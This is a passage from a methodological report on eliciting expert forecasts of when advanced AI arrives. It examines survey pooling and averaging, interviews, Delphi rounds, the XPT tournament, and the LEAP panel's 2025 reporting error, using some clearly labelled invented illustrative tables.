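He wrote entirely new code because the old analysis relied on notebooks that somebody had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Small changes of this kind have moved dates before. AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060 after changes to the code and data cleaning. Their date for FAOL from the 2016 survey is 2138 in the preprint and 2136 in the journal version.

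FAOL's curve is so flat that six years corresponds to three percentage points or less. The 774 respondents disagree so strongly that chance alone could move the average by about that much, so the last digit of either year is not meaningful. Either year is fine to quote, but 2116 is the published figure.

### When the average describes nobody

The fitted FAOL curves for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%, so an average in the middle describes very few respondents.

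Suppose 52 of 100 experts give transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving by 2100 and the other 48 give it 98%. The mean is 48%, which none of them believes, and the median is 2%, which about half would find absurd. If three of the doubters switch to 98%, the mean rises to 51% but the median jumps to 98%. An organiser with answers like these should report the two camps and their sizes, because any single number will mislead.

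A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. Grace and colleagues calculate a 95% interval around their average curve by bootstrapping. Software repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the average each time. The middle 95% of those averages forms the interval, which indicates how much the average might have differed if chance had picked other respondents from the same population.

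The split group's interval extends about 9 percentage points either side of its mean. With 10,000 people divided in the same proportions, it would shrink to about 1 point either side, although they would disagree just as much. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 interval in their own graph is narrower than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because their views converged.

In the fixed-years format, the average chance of HLMI within 20 years was 35%. Around 850 people answered in that format, so the margin of error on the average is at most about 3 points. But the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%, so reporting only "35%, plus or minus 3" would mislead readers into thinking that experts agree.

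Adamczewski therefore replaces the confidence interval with a shaded band containing the middle half of individual curves. For his pooled forecast, the band runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103. He first tried showing the middle 95%, but that band covered almost the whole graph. He is more confident in this change than in any of his others, and it is hard to argue against.

The band's values for 2103 come from extending each expert's curve, since no question mentioned that year. Someone who expects a 90% chance of HLMI within 15 years will have a curve very close to 100% after 80 years, whether or not she would call it certain. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, an online post about the reanalysis, objected that at least a quarter of these experts were apparently certain of full automation by 2103, which made them seem not much like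 experts. Some of the overconfidence is real, since more than a quarter of the people asked about retail salespeople typed 100% for 2073.

The band also reflects differences in the questions, not just disagreement among researchers. Two researchers with identical views could fall at opposite edges because one was asked about "every task" and had to name years, while the other was asked about "all occupations" and had to give probabilities.

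### One headline or two?

Adamczewski pools the task and occupation answers because he thinks readers will remember only one number. If the organisers don't supply it, someone else will choose it, and so far people have mostly chosen the task date. VentureBeat's headline, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, gives the task forecast, while the occupation date, 2116, appears only in the body of the article. Sarma and colleagues open with the task date, 2047, and give the occupation date afterwards, explaining that full automation also requires economic deployment. But respondents to both questions saw an instruction to ignore adoption, so this explanation makes a puzzling gap look sensible.

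He also notes that the organisers already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. He argues that, to be consistent, anyone who objects to merging answers that depend on the wording should object to that too, and publish four forecasts instead of two.

The two cases differ in a way that weakens this otherwise good argument. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are about the same event, so any difference between the answers must be somebody's mistake. But it is disputed whether "every task" and "all occupations" describe the same event. If they don't, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and isn't a forecast of either one.

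Choosing the weights is another difficulty. More than twice as many people answered about tasks as about occupations, so Adamczewski resamples the occupation answers to give the two questions equal influence. Counting each answer once would give tasks 69% of the weight and raise the pooled mean for 2110 from 65% to about 71%. Equal weighting, though a natural choice, makes the forecast depend on how many versions of the question the organisers wrote. If they had added a third version about "all jobs" and people had read it like "all occupations", the forecast date would have been later even though no researcher had changed her mind.

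Combining the answers into a single number doesn't prevent selective use either. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* presents the pooled forecast as a correction to the shorter dates in circulation, and follows it with an offer to bet $10,000 against people who expect superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. The title is fair to readers who have seen only the 2047 date. But the pooled forecast is also much earlier than the 2116 date that the same researchers gave for occupations, so the same data could have been used in a post with the opposite title.

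Pooling makes most sense for a reader who wants to know roughly when researchers expect machines to outperform people and has no reason to prefer either wording. A reader deciding about a particular kind of work should use the question closest to it. An organiser who pools the answers should still publish the separate forecasts beside the pooled one, as Adamczewski also wants, and give at least two points on each curve. His shortest summary is that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That is better than a single median year, but it leaves out the one-in-five chance of an earlier date, which for many readers will be the most important part of the forecast.

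## Interviews and Delphi exercises

Interviews and Delphi exercises collect experts' reasons as well as their forecast dates. Questionnaires rarely do this, so they can show that one researcher expects transformative AI by 2040 and another by 2200 without showing why. Unlike an interviewer, the organiser of a Delphi exercise passes each expert's reasons on to the other panelists, who may then change their forecasts.

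### Asking one person for a whole curve

In a structured interview about dates, the interviewer should first make sure the expert has the right event in mind, and ask for the middle date only late in the interview. In the test described earlier, for example, AI must do at least 450 of 500 sampled work tasks as well as a typical worker and for no more money. The interviewer describes a few borderline results and asks the expert whether each would count. If she says that passing means nothing until companies use the AI, she is thinking about adoption, and the interviewer can clear that up before she gives any dates.

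The interviewer next asks for the early and late dates, because an expert who names her best guess first may anchor on it and put the other dates too close to it. Suppose she gives a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045. The interviewer asks her to imagine that it's 2045 and AI has just failed the test again, and to explain why. She says that capable robots may still cost too much, and moves her 90% date to 2060. She then tries to explain how AI could pass by 2030, finds the story far-fetched, and moves her 10% date to 2032. She gives her 50% date, 2038, last.

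The interviewer now checks whether the expert's answers are consistent. The expert has given a 50% chance of a date after 2038 and a 10% chance of a date after 2060. Together these imply that if AI still hasn't passed by 2038, the chance that it won't pass until after 2060 is 10/50, or one in five. When the interviewer asks for that chance directly, the expert says one in three, which implies a 17% chance of a date after 2060. She decides that one in three is closer to what she believes and moves her 90% date to 2075. Her 10% and 90% dates are now 43 years apart, whereas a questionnaire would have recorded her original range of 15 years.

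The drawback is that the interviewer helped cause that change. An interviewer who asks only about possible delays will get later dates, and an expert may say what she thinks the interviewer wants to hear. An organiser can limit this by giving every interviewer the same prompts about reasons for both earlier and later dates, recording answers before and after the challenges, and assigning experts to interviewers at random to see whether one interviewer gets systematically earlier dates.

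Emailing follow-up questions after a survey is a compromise that takes less effort than interviews. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The organisers emailed further questions afterwards, and 18 people answered. Researchers can learn some of the reasons behind people's answers this way, but they can't catch a misreading as it happens.

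### What AI researchers have told interviewers

#### Gates's 97 conversations

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, mainly about the risks of advanced AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences. The sample is unusually good for an interview study, though it includes only those who agreed to talk.

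Gates asked whether AI would ever have the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, including those of a chief executive or a scientist, and if so when. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that it would happen. Of these, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years away and 18% further off, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

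These dates look late next to ESPAI's forecast for HLMI. A few months after the interviews, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and their combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away. Gates had asked about replacing *jobs*, however, and the survey's forecast for all occupations was 142 years, well within the interviewees' most common range. The distinction between tasks and occupations may therefore matter in interviews too, although the comparison is loose because Gates's team sorted remarks into broad ranges instead of asking for probabilities.

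Some of the interviewees' views about timing were also unsettled. Of the 97 people, 21 gave more than one answer, and nine of those both named a range of years and said that the technology would never arrive. Each of them would have had to choose one answer on a questionnaire, and it would have looked as firm as anybody else's. This supports Adamczewski's suspicion that many researchers form a view about dates only when asked.

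Among those who said "never" in the interviews, held in early 2022 before ChatGPT, the most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading there. Readers today can ask whether that reason still holds, which they couldn't do if a questionnaire had recorded only "never".

Gates's project also illustrates an interviewer's influence. Gates asked the question after a short speech about the deep learning revolution, GPT-3's abilities, and the money and talent pouring into the field, which is more or less an argument that such AI is coming. Gates also skipped some questions when a person seemed uninterested. Five or six months later, 51% of participants told the team that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That may be welcome if the aim is to get people thinking, but it complicates measuring what they already thought.

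#### Automating AI research

Three later studies asked about a narrower subject, the automation of AI research. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports one-hour interviews by the research group Epoch AI with eight AI researchers and engineers. The participants described their work and predicted what AI would be able to do within five years, by about 2029. Two expected AI to take over many engineering tasks completely, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. One participant considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

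Eight people can't show how common each view is. Even if Epoch had picked them at random, finding two great optimists among eight would be compatible with anything from about 3% to 65% of the field. (It found them through publications, personal contacts and referrals.)

The interviews are more useful for showing where experts disagree. All eight interviewees thought that coding and debugging would be easier for AI than coming up with hypotheses or interpreting results. Owen also showed them a difficult debugging problem that no AI system could solve at the time, and six said that AI able to do such work would speed up research significantly. They disagreed mainly about when such AI would exist and how much weaker tools would help in the meantime. A survey organiser can therefore ask when AI will have that ability without also asking whether it would speed up research.

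Field and colleagues invited 182 people to their 2025 interviews, and 25 (14%) agreed. ESPAI's response rate in 2023 was about the same, so interviews don't avoid non-response bias. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or recommendations, although the interviewers asked participants to suggest people who would disagree with them.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from current systems to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviews suggest that part of this difference is social. One participant told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while company participants described managers who encourage such discussions. Publishing interviews anonymously helps people speak freely, but the interviewer still knows who they are.

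Participants disagreed about timelines, but the study concentrated on how automation might happen and what to do about it. One participant noted that the time horizon might need "another five doublings" to reach tasks of 40 hours. Turning that remark into a date requires a doubling time. Five doublings, a 32-fold increase, take 20 months if each lasts four months and 35 months if each lasts seven. Two people who accept this reasoning can therefore differ by more than a year just because they assume different doubling times, a disagreement that METR's measurements can help settle.

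*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with five researchers, is even further from a date forecast, because it is about what would follow if AI could already do AI research. Recent interviews have thus produced many reasons but hardly any curves like the invented expert's.

### A Delphi exercise, round by round

Suppose that an organiser asks seven panelists for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of passing the same 500-task test.

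| Panelist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| B | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
| C | 2034 | 2035 | 2035 |
| D | 2038 | 2038 | 2037 |
| E | 2045 | 2042 | 2040 |
| F | 2060 | 2050 | 2046 |
| G | 2090 | 2055 | 2052 |
| Median | 2038 | 2038 | 2037 |
| Years between B and F | 29 | 18 | 13 |

In round 1, each panelist answers alone and gives a reason. A extends the recent trend in software tasks. F thinks that robotics will delay transformative AI. G assumes that AI counts as transformative only once most employers are using it.

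The organiser then sends everyone the median, the range from B to F, the unsigned reasons and a note that use doesn't matter. In round 2, G corrects the misreading and moves their forecast 35 years earlier. A accepts F's point about robots and moves their forecast one year later. F moves theirs ten years earlier after another panelist points out how fast robots are getting cheaper.

Before round 3, the panelists see the new figures and each other's replies to the arguments. They then change their dates only a little and offer no new reasons, so the organiser stops. The range from B to F is now less than half as wide as it was.

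#### Shared evidence or conformity?

In round 2, everyone except D moved their forecast closer to 2038. They could have done this because they learned from one another or because they disliked standing out. G's change clearly came from new information. E moved their forecast three years earlier without giving a reason, so either explanation is possible.

Moving toward the group can be rational. If six well-informed people disagree with you, their answers are evidence that you have missed something. But it also narrows the spread of answers. If all seven panelists adopted 2038 just because it was the median, they would agree perfectly without having learned anything about AI, and a reader who took their agreement as a sign of certainty would be misled.

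An organiser can start by asking everyone who changes a date to say which argument caused it. Good arguments should sometimes shift the whole panel in one direction, so a median that stays put while the extremes close in is a reason for suspicion. But people can invent a reason afterwards, so an experiment is better. With a few hundred panelists, the organiser could vary at random what they see between rounds. Here is an invented result:

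| What panelists see between rounds | Width of the middle half, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they just answer again | 30 years | 29 years |
| Other people's dates only | 30 years | 20 years |
| Other people's reasons only | 30 years | 26 years |
| Both | 30 years | 18 years |

Seeing both the group's dates and its reasons narrows the range by 11 years more than answering again does. Seeing only the dates narrows it by nine years more, and seeing only the reasons by three. (These add up to 12 because the two effects overlap a little.) In this case most of the agreement would come from following the group, so the organiser should publish the first-round spread beside the final one.

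### What experts expected of machines in 1964

Gordon and Helmer ran six panels in their RAND study, including one on automation. For the typical question they repeated, the range containing the middle half of the forecast dates narrowed to 5/8 of its original width. The automation panel's range narrowed the least, to 73% of its original width.

Some of this narrowing came from changes to the panel and the questions, not from learning about the future. Panelists dropped out and others joined, so the spread could shrink without anyone changing their mind. The organisers also stopped asking some of the questions on which people disagreed most, and reworded others between rounds. The median forecast for drugs that alter personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, and Gordon and Helmer could only guess how much of the change came from the clearer wording.

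The procedure also put pressure on people with unusual views. Only panelists whose 50% date fell outside a stated range had to explain their answer, so the easiest way to finish the form was to agree. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their method replaced face-to-face persuasion with "the milder form of anonymous social pressure". They also thought they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons and let the panel criticise those reasons, even if that took another round.

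The organisers originally asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They replaced this question with one about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they added that "understands" meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

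For the IQ version, the median was 1995 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Panelists then read a minority's argument that such a machine would come within 20 years because computers would have learned to recognise patterns by then. In the last round, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000.

General-purpose systems that can read questions like these, including the diagrams, did not appear until the 2020s, so the median was more than 30 years too early. The panel's earlier range was wider and reached 2025, but its final range stopped at 2000, so on this question the panel moved closer to agreement by dropping the later dates, which turned out to be the most accurate.

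The panelists also seem to have been overconfident. Across the study, the date by which they were 90% confident an event would happen was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they were 50% confident. If that held here, a panelist who chose 1990 as the 50% date, 26 years ahead, would have been 90% confident that the machine would exist by about 2011.

Other items can't be scored. The median date for widespread automatic decision-making by managers was 1979, but nobody had defined "widespread". Gordon and Helmer regretted asking for specific dates for gradual changes. Several clearer forecasts were also much too early, such as a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000, so the optimism wasn't confined to computers. One question about machine intelligence isn't enough to judge the Delphi method, but it shows that anonymous rounds don't protect a panel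 from an error most of its members share.

### Delphi studies of AI since 2019

Researchers have used the Delphi method widely. A critical analysis by RAND counted hundreds of published studies across the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. But the method seems to have produced few dates for the arrival of transformative AI since 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2021) reports a Delphi exercise that asked experts which questions and methods researchers should prioritise, and did not produce a forecast.

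This may be partly because a Delphi exercise is slow. Gordon and Helmer thought the two-month gaps between their rounds had caused some people to drop out, and that the passage of time alone may have changed some opinions. In 2026 a panel that took eight months to answer four questionnaires would see several new generations of AI systems in that time. Its later answers would reflect those systems as well as the other panelists' arguments, and the organiser couldn't easily separate the two. Rounds a week apart would largely avoid this. The XPT borrowed the Delphi steps of forecasting alone, exchanging reasons and revising, but had its participants argue in teams.

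### When discussion doesn't produce agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tested discussion among 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the unworried ones were superforecasters. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

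Neither side moved much toward the other. The worried group gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and the unworried group 0.12%. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question than on the one about 2100. The unworried group gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Both the deadline and the list of outcomes had changed, so it's unclear which change did more to narrow the gap.

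The participants had heard each other's arguments at length, so ignorance of the other side's case can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that experts often disagree widely about AI's dangers and when it will arrive, even when they have similar training, the same employer and the same evidence. They argue that decision-makers need consensus less than they need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. But the debate is limited evidence about forecasts of AI's arrival, because it was about catastrophe and the institute chose people for their disagreement. A panel with milder differences might well converge more.

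An organiser who wants dates can still borrow the search for questions that would change people's minds. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees something similar, and 22 of the 25 discussed milestones or evidence that could change their views, most often in coding. Suppose that two panelists expect AI to pass the 500-task test by 2034 and 2060. The organiser asks each of them what date they would give if, by the end of 2028, a robot on general sale could or couldn't wire a new house:

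| | Date now | If the robot can | If it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 2034 | 2032 | 2036 |
| Second panelist | 2060 | 2038 | 2064 |
| Gap | 26 years | 6 years | 28 years |

The panelists' disagreement must be largely about robots, since a capable robot would remove most of it. If the gap had stayed near 26 years in both columns, the organiser would know to look for another cause. Either way, the panelists don't have to agree on a date for the exercise to be useful.

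## Superforecasters and standing expert panels

The organisers of interviews and Delphi exercises choose people for what they know about AI. Another approach is to choose people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, the best known being superforecasters. An organiser can also question the same panel repeatedly to see whether its members change their minds. The XPT brought superforecasters and experts together once, in 2022, while LEAP has surveyed both groups about once a month since June 2025.

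### How people become superforecasters

The company Good Judgment keeps the list of superforecasters. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of the US intelligence services' tournament in any one year, and the rest did very well on the company's public forecasting site. In any large tournament some people finish near the top by luck, and they usually drop back the next year. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which superforecasters stayed highly accurate over several years, so most of them probably have skill.

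Superforecasters showed their skill on questions with short deadlines. A reply to a reader in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the range of those deadlines as zero to two years. It adds that Philip Tetlock, who pioneered this research, doubted that forecasts much further ahead would be useful.

A forecaster can have a good record on short-range questions and still be badly wrong on long-range ones. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening each year and another thinks it has a 2% chance. They would give it a 0.5% and a 1% chance of happening in the next six months. If the second forecaster is right, the first's expected Brier score is worse by about 0.000025, which is too little to detect in any tournament. Over the next fifty years, their forecasts would be 39% and 64%, and the same mistake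 worsens the first forecaster's expected score by about 0.06, more than 2,000 times as much.

Superforecasters learn within months how their tournament forecasts turned out and can correct their habits, but nobody gets such quick feedback on forecasts for 2050. Still, some of their habits, such as thinking in probabilities and readily revising their forecasts, should help over any time span, and most AI experts have no measured forecasting record.

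### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Some of the institute's posts swap these numbers by mistake. From June to October 2022, the participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote up the main arguments and revised their answers.

Organisers can't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting what other participants would say, both of which it could measure sooner. It wanted to know whether people who do these things well also make reliable long-range forecasts. But if the whole group is wrong, the bonus for predicting other participants' answers rewards whoever best predicts the group's mistake.

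The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members often worry about AI. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected, though nobody has tested it, that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

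#### Two questions about AI's arrival

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes two questions. One asked how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The other asked when a single AI system would pass four tests: conversing for two hours with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answering questions from many fields of expertise, solving programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learning an old Atari game within 100 hours of play.

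| Median answers | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| People answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| One system passes the four tests (50% date) | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| People answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |

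Linear interpolation between the Bostrom answers gives a 50% probability by around 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts, which is 17 and 10 years later than the same groups' dates for the four tests. Some participants may have thought that a system could pass the tests without being AGI, and others may have expected Bostrom to take a while to be convinced. Relying on a single named judge is also risky because the question runs to 2100, when Bostrom, born in 1973, would be 127.

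After the tournament, participants filled in an unpaid survey without discussing it. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or that transformed the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 25%. Linear interpolation between their tournament answers gives about 42% and 61% for the same year. Changing the question and setting thus shifted the forecasts by about 29 points for superforecasters and 36 for experts, more than the gap between the two groups, which was 19 points in the tournament and 12 in the survey. Organisers should therefore choose a definition at least as carefully as they choose forecasters.

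Small samples were also a problem. During the tournament, five AI experts gave a median chance of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the later survey, their median was 5%.

#### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite payments for persuading others. The groups' final forecasts for the four tests were 14 years apart. The tournament was mainly about catastrophic risk, and the groups disagreed most about the risk from AI.

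Several participants offered explanations in comments under the announcement. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten the original reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether team loyalty had made people stubborn. Better conversation might have helped, though the 22 people in the institute's later debate about AI risk heard each other's arguments at length and also hardly changed their views.

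The teams' written arguments suggest another reason. In one team, people who forecast early dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who forecast later dates pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Both sides knew the same history but disagreed about which part to extrapolate, so exchanging facts was unlikely to bring their forecasts closer together.

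Some teams also used other people's forecasts as evidence. One cited the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus and the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates, and argued that it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people who had studied the matter. This is sensible for a forecaster, but the tournament's dates therefore aren't independent of those from surveys and forecasting platforms, and rough agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it seems.

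### Who sits on LEAP and how it scores them

LEAP's experts are meant to be the people a policymaker would consult. The 339 who completed at least one of the first three surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. ESPAI surveys only people who publish AI research, so its sample is very different from LEAP's. However, Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between LEAP's four kinds of expert.

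The institute's full list had 4,013 experts, of whom 280 (7%) took part. Other experts joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded; for employees of leading AI companies, the shares were 18% and 8%. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results hardly change, but this doesn't rule out bias from other differences between those who were invited and those who responded.

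Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. The institute plans to run the surveys for at least three years and repeat some questions annually. It pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third.

LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities. For questions about amounts or dates, it usually asks for a 25%, 50% and 75% point and scores each with a rule that penalizes errors unequally. Suppose a panelist gives 2039 as her 25% date for an event. She loses 4 × 0.75 = 3 points if it happens four years earlier, in 2035, but only 4 × 0.25 = 1 point if it happens four years later, in 2043. Moving her date one year later would add about 0.75 points to her loss if the event comes earlier and subtract about 0.25 if it comes later. These two effects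 balance when she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the event will come before her date, so she does best by giving her true 25% date.

Cash prizes that go only to the few best scores can distort forecasts, because a panelist may have a better chance of winning with bold answers, even though they will probably be wrong. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### The 2025 reporting error

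The institute resolves LEAP's questions with published data where it can. Where there are no suitable data, it can have the panel judge what happened. One such question in the first wave led to a mistake in LEAP's best-known early result.

The question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it could do almost all of those that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no human freelancer could outperform it, and AI could also write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days, weeks or months. Panelists then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

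On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute's November 2025 report treated these vote shares as probabilities, giving rapid progress "a 23% chance". But the two are different. For example, a pollster who expects a party to get 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that it will win.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and the blogger titotal analyzed it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). The institute had asked what share of panelists would choose a scenario. A footnote in its report instead described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose a scenario, and the main text presented the answers as the probability of the scenario itself.

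A forecaster can give three different answers, depending on how she is asked, without changing her mind about AI. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. In titotal's example, she also thinks "rapid" would have a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress had been rapid and a 20% chance if it hadn't. We add the assumption that she expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 15% in the second.

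| Question | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Her own belief | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 15% | 31% |

The last answer, 31%, is an average of two possible vote results, neither of which is close to 31%. It is the best answer because LEAP scores single-number forecasts by squared error. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 15%, the likelier result.

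Working backwards shows how little the published figure reveals. Here is what a panelist who answered 23% might believe about rapid progress:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Chance of rapid progress that an answer of 23% implies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 85% | 15% | 11% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original wording would be right only if panelists expected everyone to recognise what had happened, or if they had misread the question and given their own probability. One superforecaster, David Mathers, has said publicly that he misread it. titotal thinks many others probably did too, since the scenarios fill more than three pages and nothing after them repeats the question. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, and rewording the report cannot separate them.

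The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, so a direct question about the scenario would be impossible to score, while the panelists' votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, argued that asking about the panel also helps when an expert will call progress rapid whatever happens, because that expert can still predict fairly what others will say. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

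That last point is fair, and titotal accepts it. But readers wanted to know what experts think will happen to AI, and few of the other questions addressed this as directly. titotal suggests asking each panelist for the chance of each scenario, the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who would choose it if it happened. The institute could score the second and third answers and publish the first. These questions would have taken a little longer to answer, but they would have avoided the problem.

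Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but calling this much progress "slow" might have anchored them. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a less ambitious slow scenario.

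### The panel's forecast for AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This wording is better than the 2025 version because the answer is an actual probability, but the event being forecast is still the panel's agreement rather than the existence of AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee", judged by 2025 performance, on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" in that job. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

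This is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, because it leaves out physical work, a tenth of each job's other tasks, and any need to be cheaper than people. It's harder in another way, because the AI has to beat someone better than 90% of their profession. A footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition, under which AI must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, with no limit on cost. Anyone quoting the result should use the full definition, not the footnote's.

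The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

#### How rough the 2057 date is

Allowing for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100 moves the experts' date from 2050 to about 2057. If the superforecasters' curve has the same shape, their overall date is around 2054.

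The sum assumes that the chance rises in a straight line between the published points, which probably matters little. Combining the medians of separate answers matters more, as three invented panelists show:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Second | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third | 60% | 30% | 18% |
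| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three people's overall chances is 47.5%. With other combinations of answers, the result could be too high instead. On LEAP's curve, an error of 7.5 points would move the date by five or six years. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

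Superforecasters gave later dates than experts in the XPT but an earlier one here. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Superforecasters are therefore not always the more sceptical group, but it's hard to say why the order changed, because the XPT had different experts and definitions and took place almost four years earlier.

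LEAP's next two waves covered AI's dangers (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and its possible benefits (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*), so the spring 2026 figures seem to be the panel's most recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

#### The delay before people agree

Suppose that AI first meets LEAP's definition in 2045, but only 20% of panelists think it does, because few have seen it tried in every occupation. The share rises to 40% in 2047 and 55% in 2049, and the institute records 2049 as the date. A panelist who foresaw all of this should have answered 2049, even though she expected AGI in 2045. Estimating when the technology will exist therefore requires subtracting whatever delay the panelists expected, but LEAP didn't ask them for it.

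The panel could also vote that AGI has arrived before it meets the written definition. An impressive system might persuade most panelists before anyone had checked it against the less common occupations, or panelists might vote according to their own idea of AGI instead of the written one. Most of the people voting in 2050 will also not be those who made the forecasts. Experts on the panel were 37 on average in the first wave, and many will have retired by then.

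Panel agreement has the advantage of giving an answer when no single test would satisfy everyone. An organiser can keep this advantage and measure the delay by asking both when AI will meet the definition and when most of the panel will say it has.

### How the same people's views changed

LEAP keeps the same panel, so researchers can compare each person's answers over time. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded to a question in the first wave, in mid-2025, and again about nine months later.

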